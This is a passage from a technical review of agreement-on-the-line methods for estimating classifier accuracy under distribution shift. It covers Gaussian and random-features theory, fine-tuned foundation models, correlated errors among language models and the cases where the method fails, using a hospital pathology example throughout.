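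The theorem's line passes through the origin, whereas the accuracy lines that Baek and colleagues fitted to the six strong shifts all have negative intercepts. On the CIFAR-10 shifts, the number of classes can explain this difference. With two classes, guessing scores 50%, whose probit is 0, so a line through the origin passes through the point where ID and OOD accuracy are both at chance. With ten classes, guessing scores 10%, and the fitted lines also pass almost exactly through the point for guessing. At an ID accuracy of 10%, they give an OOD accuracy of 9.8% for CIFAR-10.1, 10.2% for CIFAR-10.2, 9.7% for fog and 10.3% for snow.

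### How the Gaussian line breaks

The theorem also suggests why some shifts have no accuracy line. Suppose that the new data contain added noise of equal strength s² in every direction, so the covariance becomes Σ + s²I. The variance of a classifier's score then grows by the factor

1 + s² · ‖θ‖² / θᵀΣθ

which depends on θ unless the original cloud was equally wide in all directions. Classifiers that rely on directions with little variation lose the most.

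The effect can be large. In one of Miller and colleagues' simulations, 490 of the 500 input dimensions had a variance of 0.5, the other ten had a variance of 0.005, and the noise added 0.125 to the variance of each. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy that used only the 490 high-variance dimensions would fall to 93%, because the variance of its score would grow by a factor of 1.25. A classifier with the same ID accuracy that used only the ten low-variance dimensions would fall to 63%, because the variance of its score would grow by a factor of 26.

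Photographs have far more variance in some directions than in others, which could explain why Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 gave no clear line (R² of 0.44), while noise with the same covariance as the images gave a tighter fit (R² of 0.93). *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* later checked the theorem's conditions on the internal features of trained networks.

Models can also fall off the line when classifiers are not independent of the direction in which the means move. An adversary who knows a classifier's weights can move the means in the direction that reduces its accuracy most. Pretraining can instead lift a model above the line if the extra data contain information about the shift. The fourth hospital's staining is presumably not adversarial, but the theorem provides no way to check the shape of the covariance in a network's features without labels,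 because the features must be examined class by class.

### Similar predictions as a reason for the line

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) starts from the observation that image classifiers make similar mistakes. On ImageNet, the probability that two models are both right or both wrong about an image is about 0.25 higher than if their errors were independent. The paper does not assume that the data are Gaussian.

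Their first condition is that a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. For models i and j, with j at least as accurate as i on ID data,

P[i is right and j is wrong] ≤ ζ

for some small ζ. Among 66 ImageNet models, this probability was below 0.09 for every pair and below 0.05 for 76% of pairs.

The second condition limits the size of the shift. For any three models, we can group the images by which of the three classify them correctly. The condition applies to the six groups where the models are neither all right nor all wrong. If a group makes up a fraction p of the old data, its fraction of the new data must lie between (1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ and (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂. In the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, all the groups satisfied this with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008.

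If ζ is zero, there is a simple explanation for why the two conditions lead to a line. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The second model correctly classifies every image the first does, plus another 10% of the images, and the third adds a further 10%. If the shift changes the sizes of these two 10% groups by similar factors, the two gains in accuracy will still be similar to each other on the new data, so the three models stay close to a line.

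With ζ = 0.05 and the ImageNetV2 values, Mania and Sra calculated that three such models lie within 4.2 percentage points of some line. With narrower limits that 95% of the groups satisfied, they calculated a distance of at most 2.3 points. Real ImageNet models lie even closer, within one point of their probit line.

Neither condition is enough alone. Mania and Sra constructed three models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% that satisfy the first condition perfectly on both datasets but have OOD accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90%. The middle model is 20 points above the line through the other two. In another example, the shift is as small as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, but the models err independently. Their OOD accuracies are 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the middle model is 16 points below the line.

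The analysis also casts some doubt on whether the probit transform has a deeper meaning. For the ImageNet models, a curve made of two straight segments on ordinary axes fits almost as well as the probit line, with an R² of 0.997 against 0.998. Mania and Sra suggested that the good probit fit might be partly luck.

These conditions are sufficient but may not explain every line. For the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, δ₂ has to be 1.7 to cover all the groups, which makes the guarantee very weak, although the measured line is one of the tightest known. A user also can't check the second condition on a new dataset, because sorting the new images by which models classify them correctly requires OOD labels.

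### An accuracy line without a matching agreement line

Neither of these theories says that agreement follows the accuracy line. With two classes, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and they are both wrong on a fraction e₁₂ of the data, then

Agr = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

An accuracy line determines how e₁ and e₂ change under a shift, but not how e₁₂ changes, which depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. With more than two classes, agreement also depends on how often two wrong models choose the same wrong class.

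The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Take two linear classifiers in the Gaussian setting, each with 95% ID accuracy, and a shift with a slope of 0.5. The OOD accuracy of each is Φ(0.5 × 1.645), or 79.5%. If their errors are independent given the label, their agreements are

Agr_ID = 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

Agr_OOD = 0.795² + 0.205² = 67.4%

The accuracy line would take an agreement of 90.5% to 74.4%, so the actual agreement is seven points too low.

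If the classifiers' scores are correlated, the bivariate normal distribution gives their agreement. The shift rescales the whole covariance, so it leaves the correlation unchanged. Each classifier's accuracy stays the same throughout the table.

| Correlation between scores, given the label | ID agreement | OOD agreement | OOD agreement predicted by the accuracy line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 67.4% | 74.4% |
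| 0.5 | 92.4% | 77.0% | 76.3% |
| 0.9 | 96.4% | 89.8% | 81.5% |
| 1 (identical classifiers) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agreement is close to the accuracy line when the classifiers' errors have a correlation of about 0.5, well below it when the errors are independent, and well above it when the correlation is 0.9. Identical classifiers agree on everything before and after the shift, so their agreement is consistent with any slope.

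The third row is dangerous for a hospital because it would lead the hospital to overestimate accuracy. A line through the origin and that pair's agreements would have a slope of 0.71 instead of 0.5, which gives an estimated OOD accuracy of 88% for classifiers whose true accuracy is 79%. Shared mistakes produce the same kind of overestimate in the experiments by Liang and colleagues.

Mania and Sra's condition doesn't guarantee a match either. Suppose, again with two classes, that the weaker of two models is never right where the stronger one is wrong, on either ID or OOD data. They then disagree only where the stronger model is right and the weaker one is wrong, so their disagreement equals the difference between their accuracies. If a shift lowers every model's accuracy by 10 points, models with 80% and 90% ID accuracy have 70% and 80% OOD accuracy. The difference stays at 10 points, so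 the models agree on 90% of both the ID and the OOD data. Agreement therefore doesn't follow the accuracy line, which maps 90% ID to 80% OOD.

In this example the two lines have the same slope, but the agreement line is 10 points higher. In general, on ordinary axes, if the accuracy line has slope a and intercept b, the agreement line for such models has slope a and intercept 1 − a. The two lines coincide only if a model with perfect ID accuracy would also have perfect OOD accuracy. So the similarity between models that helps explain the accuracy line can also raise the agreement line above it.

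### Disagreement in random-features models

Lee and colleagues analysed error and disagreement together, in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The inputs are vectors of d numbers from a normal distribution, and the quantity to predict is a linear function of the input plus noise. This is regression, so the output is a number instead of a class. The learner is the two-layer network from Lee and colleagues' experiments, with width N,

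f(x) = (1/√N) · cᵀσ(Wx/√d)

where σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. W holds the fixed random weights of the first layer, and ridge regression on n training examples fits the second-layer weights c. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ on large weights. The shift changes the covariance of the inputs, and n, d and N all grow large in fixed proportions.

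Disagreement is again the average squared difference between two networks' outputs. Each point on the plots represents one width N. Lee and colleagues asked whether OOD disagreement is a linear function of ID disagreement as the width changes. The answer depends on what the two networks share. The table covers the limit where the penalty λ goes to zero.

| Disagreement | Training examples | First-layer weights | Width greater than n | Width less than n |
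|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Different | Different | Exact line | No line |
| Shared-sample | Same | Different | Exact line through the origin | No line |
| Shared-weight | Different | Same | No line | No line |

Shared-sample disagreement is closest to ALine's usual setting, in which several networks learn from the same training images. When the width exceeds n, the formulas of Lee and colleagues reduce to

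Dis_ID = C_ID · n/(N − n)

Dis_OOD = C_OOD · n/(N − n)

where neither C_ID nor C_OOD depends on the width. Widening the network shrinks both disagreements by the same factor, so the points lie on a line through the origin with slope C_OOD/C_ID. With 1,000 training examples, for instance, going from a width of 3,000 to 49,000 shrinks both by a factor of 24.

Independent disagreement has an extra term on each dataset that doesn't change with the width, which adds an intercept but leaves the slope unchanged. Shared-weight disagreement has an extra term that changes with the width in a different way, so its points can't follow a line. In networks narrower than n, the constants depend on the width, and the linear relation no longer holds for any of the three kinds of disagreement.

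### Equal slopes, different intercepts

Lee and colleagues also compared the disagreement line with the line for prediction error. In wide networks without a penalty, the two lines have exactly the same slope, as Baek and colleagues had observed for agreement and accuracy. But their intercepts can differ.

The usual breakdown of squared error helps to explain this. Expected squared error is the sum of three parts:

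- the noise in the quantity to be predicted
- the squared bias, which is the error that would remain after averaging over many trained networks
- the variance, which is how much individual networks scatter around that average

The disagreement between two independently trained networks is exactly twice the variance and does not include the noise or bias. If widening the networks changes only their variance, error and disagreement change in proportion, and their lines have the same slope. The noise and bias affect only the intercept of the error line.

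As the width grows without limit, shared-sample disagreement falls to zero on both datasets, but the error does not. Very wide networks would all give the same answers on the fourth hospital's slides, including the same wrong ones, so their agreement could not be used to estimate their error.

Adding a ridge penalty λ makes the exact lines approximate. Lee and colleagues proved an upper bound on the deviation from these lines for both disagreement and error, and the bound shrinks to zero as λ does. The bound is loosest for networks whose width is close to the number of training examples. For shared-sample disagreement, it also shrinks to zero as the networks become very wide.

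### Tests on real images

Although real images are not Gaussian and their labels are not linear functions of the pixels, shared-sample disagreement followed a line in the experiments on CIFAR-10-C, Tiny ImageNet-C and Camelyon17, as the theory predicts. Lee and colleagues calculated the line's slope in advance from the covariances of the old and new images, which requires no labels. On CIFAR-10-C fog, error and disagreement followed lines with different intercepts, as the theory allows. They couldn't calculate the intercept of the error line because it depends on the unknown noise level, so they fitted it to the measured errors, which requires OOD labels.

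Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear error line on the other two datasets to a change in the relation between images and labels. This is plausible for Camelyon17, where a new stain can change what a given colour indicates about the tissue. It is less obvious for Tiny ImageNet-C, since fog does not change what an image shows, although it may change which pixel patterns are useful for a simple model. The researchers did not test the explanation separately, for example by changing the relation between images and labels while keeping the images fixed.

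The theory predicts equal slopes for random-features models, but in earlier measurements of such models by Baek and colleagues, the agreement slope closely matched the accuracy slope only on CIFAR-10.2. The two results are hard to compare directly because the theory uses the squared difference between outputs, which can change a lot without changing any predicted class, whereas Baek and colleagues compared predicted classes and applied the probit transform. The theory is good evidence that equal slopes can arise without calibration in networks that differ only in width. It does not explain why the intercepts also nearly match in networks that train all their layers, and ALine needs both the slopes and the intercepts to match.

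## Experiments on fine-tuned foundation models

Most of the networks in the 2022 measurements started from random weights and trained for tens or hundreds of passes through the data. A hospital today would more likely fine-tune a foundation model, which means training it a little further on the hospital's own slides. Linear probing, the method that needs the least compute, leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains only a linear head, the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into class scores. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, but usually in small steps and for only a few passes.

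Fine-tuning the same model ten times is an easy way to get ten classifiers, but they may be too similar for ALine, which requires agreement between models to fall along with accuracy under distribution shift. The classifiers start from the same weights and stay close to them, so on unfamiliar images they may all rely on what the pretrained model learned and make the same mistakes. Accuracy would then fall while agreement stayed high.

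### Varying one source of randomness at a time

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* describes a controlled experiment on this problem. The researchers fine-tuned one pretrained model many times and let the copies differ in only one of three ways:

- the random starting weights of the linear head
- the order of the training examples
- the training examples themselves, with a separate random 10% for each copy

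The image classifiers used a version of CLIP. The language models were GPT-2 Medium, OPT-125M and BERT, including 450 fully fine-tuned copies of the first two combined. For reading comprehension, the output head predicts where the answer starts and ends in the passage. The researchers stopped training at different points to spread out the copies' in-distribution accuracies.

The table shows the MAPE of the resulting accuracy estimates. For fully fine-tuned CLIP, the paper does not specify which version of ALine it used. All other estimates come from ALine-D.

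| Model | Trained part | New data | Different heads | Different order | Different subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Head | CIFAR-10-C | 14.64 | 37.01 | 35.85 |
| CLIP | All weights | CIFAR-10-C | 29.37 | 69.98 | 33.57 |
| GPT-2 Medium | All weights | SQuAD-Shifts, Amazon | 6.34 | 10.30 | 16.21 |
| GPT-2 Medium | All weights | SQuAD-Shifts, Reddit | 3.48 | 9.59 | 13.94 |
| OPT-125M | All weights | SQuAD-Shifts, Amazon | 6.54 | 11.37 | 11.15 |
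| OPT-125M | All weights | SQuAD-Shifts, Reddit | 5.43 | 8.70 | 9.65 |
| BERT | All weights | SQuAD-Shifts, Amazon | 14.70 | 16.55 | 22.13 |
| BERT | All weights | SQuAD-Shifts, Reddit | 8.62 | 9.16 | 18.64 |
| OPT-125M | All weights | SNLI | 11.70 | 15.40 | 15.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Head | SNLI | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| OPT-125M | Head | SNLI | 5.4 | 12.4 | 8.6 |

Different heads gave the lowest error in ten of the eleven rows. The exception is GPT-2 Medium with only its head trained, where different subsets did slightly better. The advantage of different heads is large for linear probes on CLIP. On OfficeHome, ALine-S errors for these probes were 10% to 14% with different heads and 21% to 110% with different orders. The advantage is much smaller in some of the language rows. For BERT on Reddit passages, the difference between 8.62% and 9.16% could easily be chance, and the paper gives no error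 bars.

An error can be lower than those in the other two columns and still be too high to be useful. For example, the 29.37% error for fully fine-tuned CLIP would not help a hospital. The 14.64% error for linear probes is an average over all 19 corruptions, including the four that fail the R² check.

The copies in the subset column trained on only a tenth of the data, which is a possible confound. The researchers therefore also compared the three sources at equal amounts of training data, from 10% to 100%, and still concluded that only different heads reliably make the two lines match. The result also held when they changed the learning rate or batch size on CLIP, and when they replaced full fine-tuning of GPT-2 with three methods that train only a small number of weights.

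These experiments also revise the 2022 conclusion that the relation is specific to neural networks. A linear head on CLIP features is a linear model, yet when the heads started from different random weights, the accuracy and agreement lines matched, even with only ten labelled training images per class. CLIP and the head together still form a deep network, so the experiments show only that the trained part need not be deep.

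### Why R² gives no warning

When the copies differed only in data order or subset, their agreements still followed a tight line. But this line was steeper than the accuracy line and close to the diagonal, on which OOD agreement equals ID agreement. The diagonal has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so ALine-S returns the ID accuracy as its estimate:

estimated Acc_OOD(h) = Φ(1 · Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(h)) + 0) = Acc_ID(h)

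Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on ID data and 70% accurate on the new slides. ALine-S would estimate 95%, a relative error of 36%. The high R² would make this estimate look trustworthy, so the hospital would conclude that the new stain does not reduce accuracy.

An agreement line near the diagonal can also be correct. On three of the language shifts (SQuAD to New York Times articles, SQuAD to new Wikipedia articles, and MNLI to MNLI Mismatched), the models lost little accuracy, so the accuracy line was also near the diagonal. To tell the two cases apart, a user could train a second set of copies, each with a new random head. If the new agreement line is clearly lower, the models in the first set were too similar. This check takes very little compute with linear probing.

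### Why the starting head might matter

The researchers offered no theory for the importance of the head. For linear probing, the way gradient descent works suggests a partial explanation. Take two heads with different starting weights, trained on the same images with squared error and step size η. Along a principal direction of the features with mean square λ, the difference between the two heads shrinks at a fixed rate:

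difference after t steps = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ · initial difference

If ηλ is 0.01, 500 steps remove more than 99% of the difference. If ηλ is 0.0001, 95% of it remains. So the heads become nearly identical along directions in which the training images vary a lot, but keep most of their random initial differences along directions in which the images vary little. These remaining differences have little effect on ID predictions. New images may vary more in those directions, as with the Gaussian noise that breaks the accuracy line, and the heads would then disagree more often. Heads with the same starting weights have no initial differences, and shuffling the training images adds only small fluctuations.

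This could explain why different heads lower OOD agreement, but not why agreement falls by about the amount needed to match the accuracy line. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

### When the source of randomness matters less

The researchers also trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 from random weights for up to 200 passes through the training data and tested them on the snow corruption. All three sources of randomness gave matching lines. The researchers suggest that the source matters less when training moves the weights further from their common starting point, which it does most in networks trained from scratch and least in linear probes.

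The results for CLIP only partly fit this. Full fine-tuning nearly closed the gap between using different data subsets and using different heads, but using different data orders still more than doubled the error. The from-scratch result also comes from only one architecture and one corruption.

Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement between networks came closest to error when the networks trained on separate images. The poor results for subsets don't contradict this finding, because Jiang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and made the comparison without distribution shift.

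All three sources also worked when GPT-2 wrote its answers to SQuAD questions itself instead of marking words in the passage. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This task needs no new head, so they randomised the starting weights of those matrices instead. ALine-S predicted F1 with errors of 1.3 to 3.5 points. The researchers suggest that choosing each word from the whole vocabulary lets the copies diverge enough. But these models were weak. Comparing the prediction errors in points with the percentage errors implies average F1 scores of only about 20% to 30%. The answers were also short, and the researchers did not test long-form generation.

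### Mixing different pretrained models

A user could instead avoid near-identical copies by fine-tuning several different foundation models. But models pretrained on different data may lose different amounts of accuracy under the same shift and so follow separate accuracy lines. Pairs of unrelated models may also agree too little, or by amounts that depend on how much their pretraining data overlap, so their agreement rates may scatter.

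The researchers fine-tuned eleven language models of up to 7 billion parameters on SQuAD or MNLI. The models were three versions of OPT, four sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Llama 2, and the instruction-following Llama models Alpaca and Vicuna. For each shift, all of the models fell on one accuracy line, and the agreement line nearly matched it. Pairs of models with different pretraining also followed the agreement line.

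Mixing foundation models may even improve the estimates. On SNLI, ALine-D's error was 2.90% with the mixed collection, which also used random heads, and 11.70% with fully fine-tuned copies of OPT-125M alone. On the Amazon passages, it was 3.61% with the mixed collection and 6.34% with GPT-2 Medium alone. On Reddit, the errors were almost the same. These comparisons are rough because the collections also differ in size and model accuracy.

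Image models are less uniform than the language models. In earlier work, linear heads on CLIP, EfficientNet, ViT and BYOL followed different accuracy trends under shift. The researchers suspect that the language models share a line because their pretraining texts are more alike, but they did not test this. A hospital that mixes pathology models from several developers can't assume that the models share a line, so it would be safer to fit a separate line to each model's copies.

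### Models without fine-tuning

Many people now use language models zero-shot, giving the model instructions and a question without training it on the task. The researchers tested this with checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, saved during its pretraining. For both F1 score and agreement, the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution values was only weakly linear, so ALine had no reliable line to use. In this case, a user could have seen the problem from the low R².

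This is one series of checkpoints from one model, so it provides little evidence about a collection of finished models from different companies. But it shows that the results for fine-tuned models don't necessarily hold for prompting. Zero-shot use also makes it harder to say which data are in-distribution, since the user did not train the model and often doesn't know what was in its training data.

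### Tests on newer models

GPT-2 was released in 2019 and Llama 2 in 2023. A search of arXiv found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that fits the agreement line to current language or vision-language models. Two papers from 2026 do use agreement to choose among models, but in simpler ways.

The one closest to the fourth hospital's problem is *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), which compares pretrained models on images of blood cells from new sources. One of its selectors scales each model's ID accuracy by the ratio of its agreements with the other models:

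estimated Acc_OOD(h) = Acc_ID(h) · Agr_OOD(h) / Agr_ID(h)

This score had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with true performance on the new data, compared with 0.27 for ID accuracy alone. OOD agreement alone also reached 0.88, so the ID terms added nothing to the ranking. The comparison used equal numbers of each cell type, which real blood samples do not have. A rival score based on the spread of predicted classes did slightly better with equal numbers but failed when the proportions were uneven. Nobody has tested the agreement scores with uneven proportions.

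Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tested open vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt, on questions that asked whether a certain object was in the image. One selector chose from 21 candidates the model that agreed most with the others, without fitting a line. The table gives its regret, which is the chosen model's error rate minus that of the best available model, in percentage points. It also gives the regret of choosing the model with the lowest error on labelled source questions and of choosing at random.

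| Test questions | Highest agreement | Lowest source error | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random objects | 1.7 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Objects that the scene suggests, half of them absent | 2.4 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Mostly misleading, COCO images | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Mostly misleading, Objects365 images | 8.0 | 12.5 | 8.7 |
| Mostly misleading, OpenImages images | 12.8 | 13.6 | 11.1 |

Each misleading question is about an object that is absent from the image, although objects that usually appear with it are present. On COCO, nearly all the models answered these questions correctly, and choosing a model by agreement yielded a good one. On the other two image collections, where the models made many more mistakes, choosing by agreement was about as good as choosing at random.

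Agreement did worse on DASH-B, a set of web images selected to make such models report objects that aren't there. Its regret was 15.5 points, which Mohammad and Younis attribute to images that mislead most of the models at once. In another test, they pasted onto each image a sentence denying that a visible object was there. When this text misled the models most often, agreement had an average regret of 17 points on one set of images and 33 on another. ATC did worse on both, at 41 and 44 points.

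These results show that current models can share mistakes on a large scale, but they are not direct evidence against the fitted line because they concern raw agreement. Yes-or-no questions are an especially hard case because two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

### Shared mistakes among language models

With more than two possible answers, agreement depends on how often the models' wrong answers match:

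Agr = P(both right) + c · P(both wrong)

where c is the probability that the two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured c on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, it averaged 0.60, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 0.33. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 0.42 against 0.13.

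Two models that are each 60% accurate on new questions and both wrong on 30% of them are both right on 50%. If their wrong answers match only by chance, so that c, the rate at which they match when both models are wrong, is 1/3, the models agree on 60% of the questions, which happens to equal their accuracy. If c is 0.60, the Helm average, they agree on 68%. Agreement may overestimate accuracy more in some subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, among 15 models answering questions about Colombian law, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With c at 0.87, the two models above would agree on 76% of the questions.

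Using a strong model to grade other models' answers has the same weakness, because it measures their agreement with the grader. Kim and colleagues found that such a grader overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models used as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

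Choosing models from different developers somewhat reduces the correlation between their errors. Across 17 vision-language models, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. It estimates that the 17 models carry about as much information as three independent ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Some of this correlation arises because certain questions are hard for every model.

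Shared mistakes are a bigger problem for raw agreement than for ALine. ALine goes wrong only when the shift changes the overlap in mistakes by more or less than the accuracy line implies. The leaderboard figures don't show whether this happens, because they measure the overlap within one set of questions, not how it changes from an old set to a new one.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This is still a concern for ALine. In a collection of strong and weak models, agreement would exceed accuracy by different amounts for strong and weak pairs, which could tilt the agreement line away from the accuracy line. The models in the 2024 experiments were mostly small and weak, so the match between their agreement and accuracy lines is limited evidence about current models.

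Agreement between current models is still informative when their mistakes differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) has a panel of independently trained models each solve a problem once, then takes the most common answer. On mathematics problems, this did as well as the best model trained to check reasoning, and it did better on science questions outside the checkers' training. Shared mistakes limit the panel's accuracy. On the Colombian law questions, where mistakes overlapped heavily, a majority vote of all 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%.

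## Shifts on which the relation fails

A hospital can use the R² check to detect some of ALine's failures, but not others. For users, the most important difference between failures is therefore whether unlabelled data can reveal them.

| Failure | Accuracies | Agreements | Can a user see it without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter | No clear line | No clear line | Yes, R² is low |
| Mismatched lines | Close to a line | Close to a different line | Not from R², and sometimes not at all |
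| Inverse relation | Better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy | Unknown | Unknown |
| Curves | A curve | A different curve | Sometimes, if the networks vary enough in accuracy |

### Scattered accuracies and agreements

On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a linear trend, so a hospital with similar slides would find a low R² for agreement and know not to use the line to predict accuracy.

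Miller and colleagues looked for the cause of this scatter. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relation. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to make a network less sensitive to such changes, reduced the spread in OOD accuracy but did not remove it. They also suspected that the scatter arises because patches from the same slide are too similar. To simulate this with CIFAR-10, they made many altered copies of a small set of images. OOD accuracy varied much more when the test set consisted of such copies than when the training set did. Camelyon17's OOD patches come from only ten slides, which may explain some of the scatter. Patches from more slides might give a tighter relation, but a simulation with other images can't confirm this.

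The cause is clearer for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. The noise changes the shape of the covariance, which lowers some networks' accuracy far more than others'. Pairs of networks with the same ID agreement can then differ in OOD agreement. In the earlier calculation, noise lowered a robust classifier's accuracy from 95% to 93% and a fragile one's from 95% to 63%. If two classifiers of each type are paired, with independent errors within each pair, both pairs agree on 90.5% of the ID images. On the noisy images, the robust pair agrees on 87% and the fragile pair on 53%.

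How linear the accuracy trend is also depends on the original images. Miller and colleagues found that every corruption gave a more linear trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but they did not explain the difference. ALine still can't be relied on under Gaussian noise with either dataset, at least for linear heads on CLIP, whose agreements failed the R² check on both. Adapting the networks to the new data can restore a linear trend on some shifts of this kind.

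### A tight agreement line in the wrong place

R² is high whenever the agreements follow a tight line, even if that line differs from the accuracy line. Fine-tuned copies that are too similar produce this failure, and a user can catch it by training new copies with different random heads. No such check would help in the following hypothetical example.

Suppose the fourth hospital's patches look exactly like the old ones, but the correct label of a random 20% of them is the opposite of what it would have been before. This could happen if pathologists settled some cases with a test that the images don't show. A network is right on a new patch if it would have been right before and the label did not flip, or if it would have been wrong and the label did flip:

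Acc_OOD = 0.8 · Acc_ID + 0.2 · (1 − Acc_ID) = 0.2 + 0.6 · Acc_ID

| ID accuracy | True OOD accuracy | ALine estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 85% | 71% | 85% |
| 90% | 74% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% | 95% |

The accuracies lie exactly on a line on ordinary axes, and on probit axes a line fits these four networks with an R² of 0.99. Since the images have not changed, every pair of networks agrees as often on the new data as on the old. The agreement line is therefore the diagonal, with an R² of 1 apart from sampling error. ALine-S returns each network's ID accuracy, and ALine-D returns the same figure because no pair deviates from the line.

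Other label-free methods do no better. The networks' confidence is the same on both datasets, so ATC and DOC-Feat also predict no drop in accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound relies on a critic that disagrees with the network more often on new images than on old ones, and no critic can do that when the images have the same distribution. With 10,000 patches from each source, the bound for a network with 5% ID error would be about 8%, while the true error is 23%.

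Labeling 50 randomly chosen patches would expose the problem. The hospital would expect two or three mistakes from a network with 95% accuracy, but it would find eleven or twelve.

Real shifts rarely change only the labels, but a change in the labels can accompany a change in appearance, as Lee and colleagues suspect for Camelyon17. If a new stain lowers a network's accuracy by five points and a different rule for marking small tumours lowers it by another ten, agreement could reflect the first loss but not the second.

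### Why no estimator can succeed on every shift

Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Unlimited labelled ID data and unlimited unlabelled OOD data would determine the joint distribution of ID inputs and labels, p_ID(x, y), and the distribution of OOD inputs, p_OOD(x). These data would not determine p_OOD(y | x), the probability of each label for a given OOD input. Their result is that one can work out the OOD accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if the two known distributions, together with any assumptions about the shift, leave just one possibility for p_OOD(y | x).

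One direction is immediate, because a known p_OOD(y | x) gives the accuracy of any classifier. For the other, take two classes, 0 and 1, and suppose that two different label distributions, p and q, both fit everything that is known. Build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever p makes class 1 more likely than q does, and 1 wherever p makes it less likely. The classifier's error under p exceeds its error under q by

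∫ |p(1 | x) − q(1 | x)| · p_OOD(x) dx

which is greater than zero. An estimator receives the same data in both cases and returns the same answer, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. A user who did know p_OOD(y | x) could simply pick the most likely label for each input. Estimating the accuracy of arbitrary classifiers is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the new data.

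Assumptions can make the problem solvable, but different assumptions give different answers. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, but an invented example is simpler. Suppose half of the old patches contain tumour, and 90% of the tumour patches are dark, as are 30% of the others. A classifier that calls every dark patch tumour has an ID accuracy of 80%. Dark patches make up 60% of the old patches and 40% of the patches at the new hospital.

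- Under covariate shift, the probability of tumour in a dark patch or a light patch stays the same. Then 75% of dark patches contain tumour and 87.5% of light ones don't, so accuracy rises to 82.5%.
- Under label shift, tumour becomes rarer, but tumour and healthy tissue each look as they did before. Then one patch in six contains tumour, and accuracy falls to 73.3%.

The unlabelled patches are identical in the two cases, so an estimator that predicts accuracy correctly in one is off by nine points in the other.

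The theorem doesn't rule out methods that work on many real shifts. Its proof uses a classifier designed to separate the two possibilities, and ordinary networks may never behave that way. Baek and colleagues looked for a plausible assumption about how neural networks behave. Without labels, a user can check the part of their assumption that says the agreements follow a line, but not the part that says the accuracies follow the same line.

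### Better ID accuracy with worse OOD accuracy

Under some shifts, the networks that do best on the old data do worst on the new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this on Camelyon17, where earlier studies had reported no clear relation. They began with ten copies of a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the linear head of each copy, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They then repeated the procedure with a method that trains 24 heads together and penalises them for relying on the same features, which gave 24,000 more.

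When ordinary heads on the same copy were trained for different numbers of passes, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. Their ID accuracies spanned a narrow range, and the pattern was clearer for some copies than for others. The diversified heads covered a much wider range and showed the decline clearly. They also showed a rising trend alongside it, which suggests that OOD accuracy peaks and then declines as a head fits the training data more closely. Teney and colleagues presented these results as plots, without correlation coefficients.

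They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of how they chose their models. When they kept only the ordinary heads trained for ten passes and plotted all ten copies together, the points formed a vertical band instead of a falling pattern. This explanation fits Camelyon17 well but CIFAR-10 less well, because Miller and colleagues tested a network on CIFAR-10 after every pass and still found all the points on one rising line.

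The type of failure evidently depends on the collection of models as well as the shift. A hospital that trains many different networks on data like Camelyon17 may see scatter and a low R². If it instead retrains the head of one network many times, or saves checkpoints from one training run, it may see an inverse relation.

Teney and colleagues also trained standard models on five other datasets, with ten seeds per method, and recorded their performance after every pass.

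| Dataset | Task and shift | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Sorting paper abstracts into 172 categories, from a different period | Clear trade-off |
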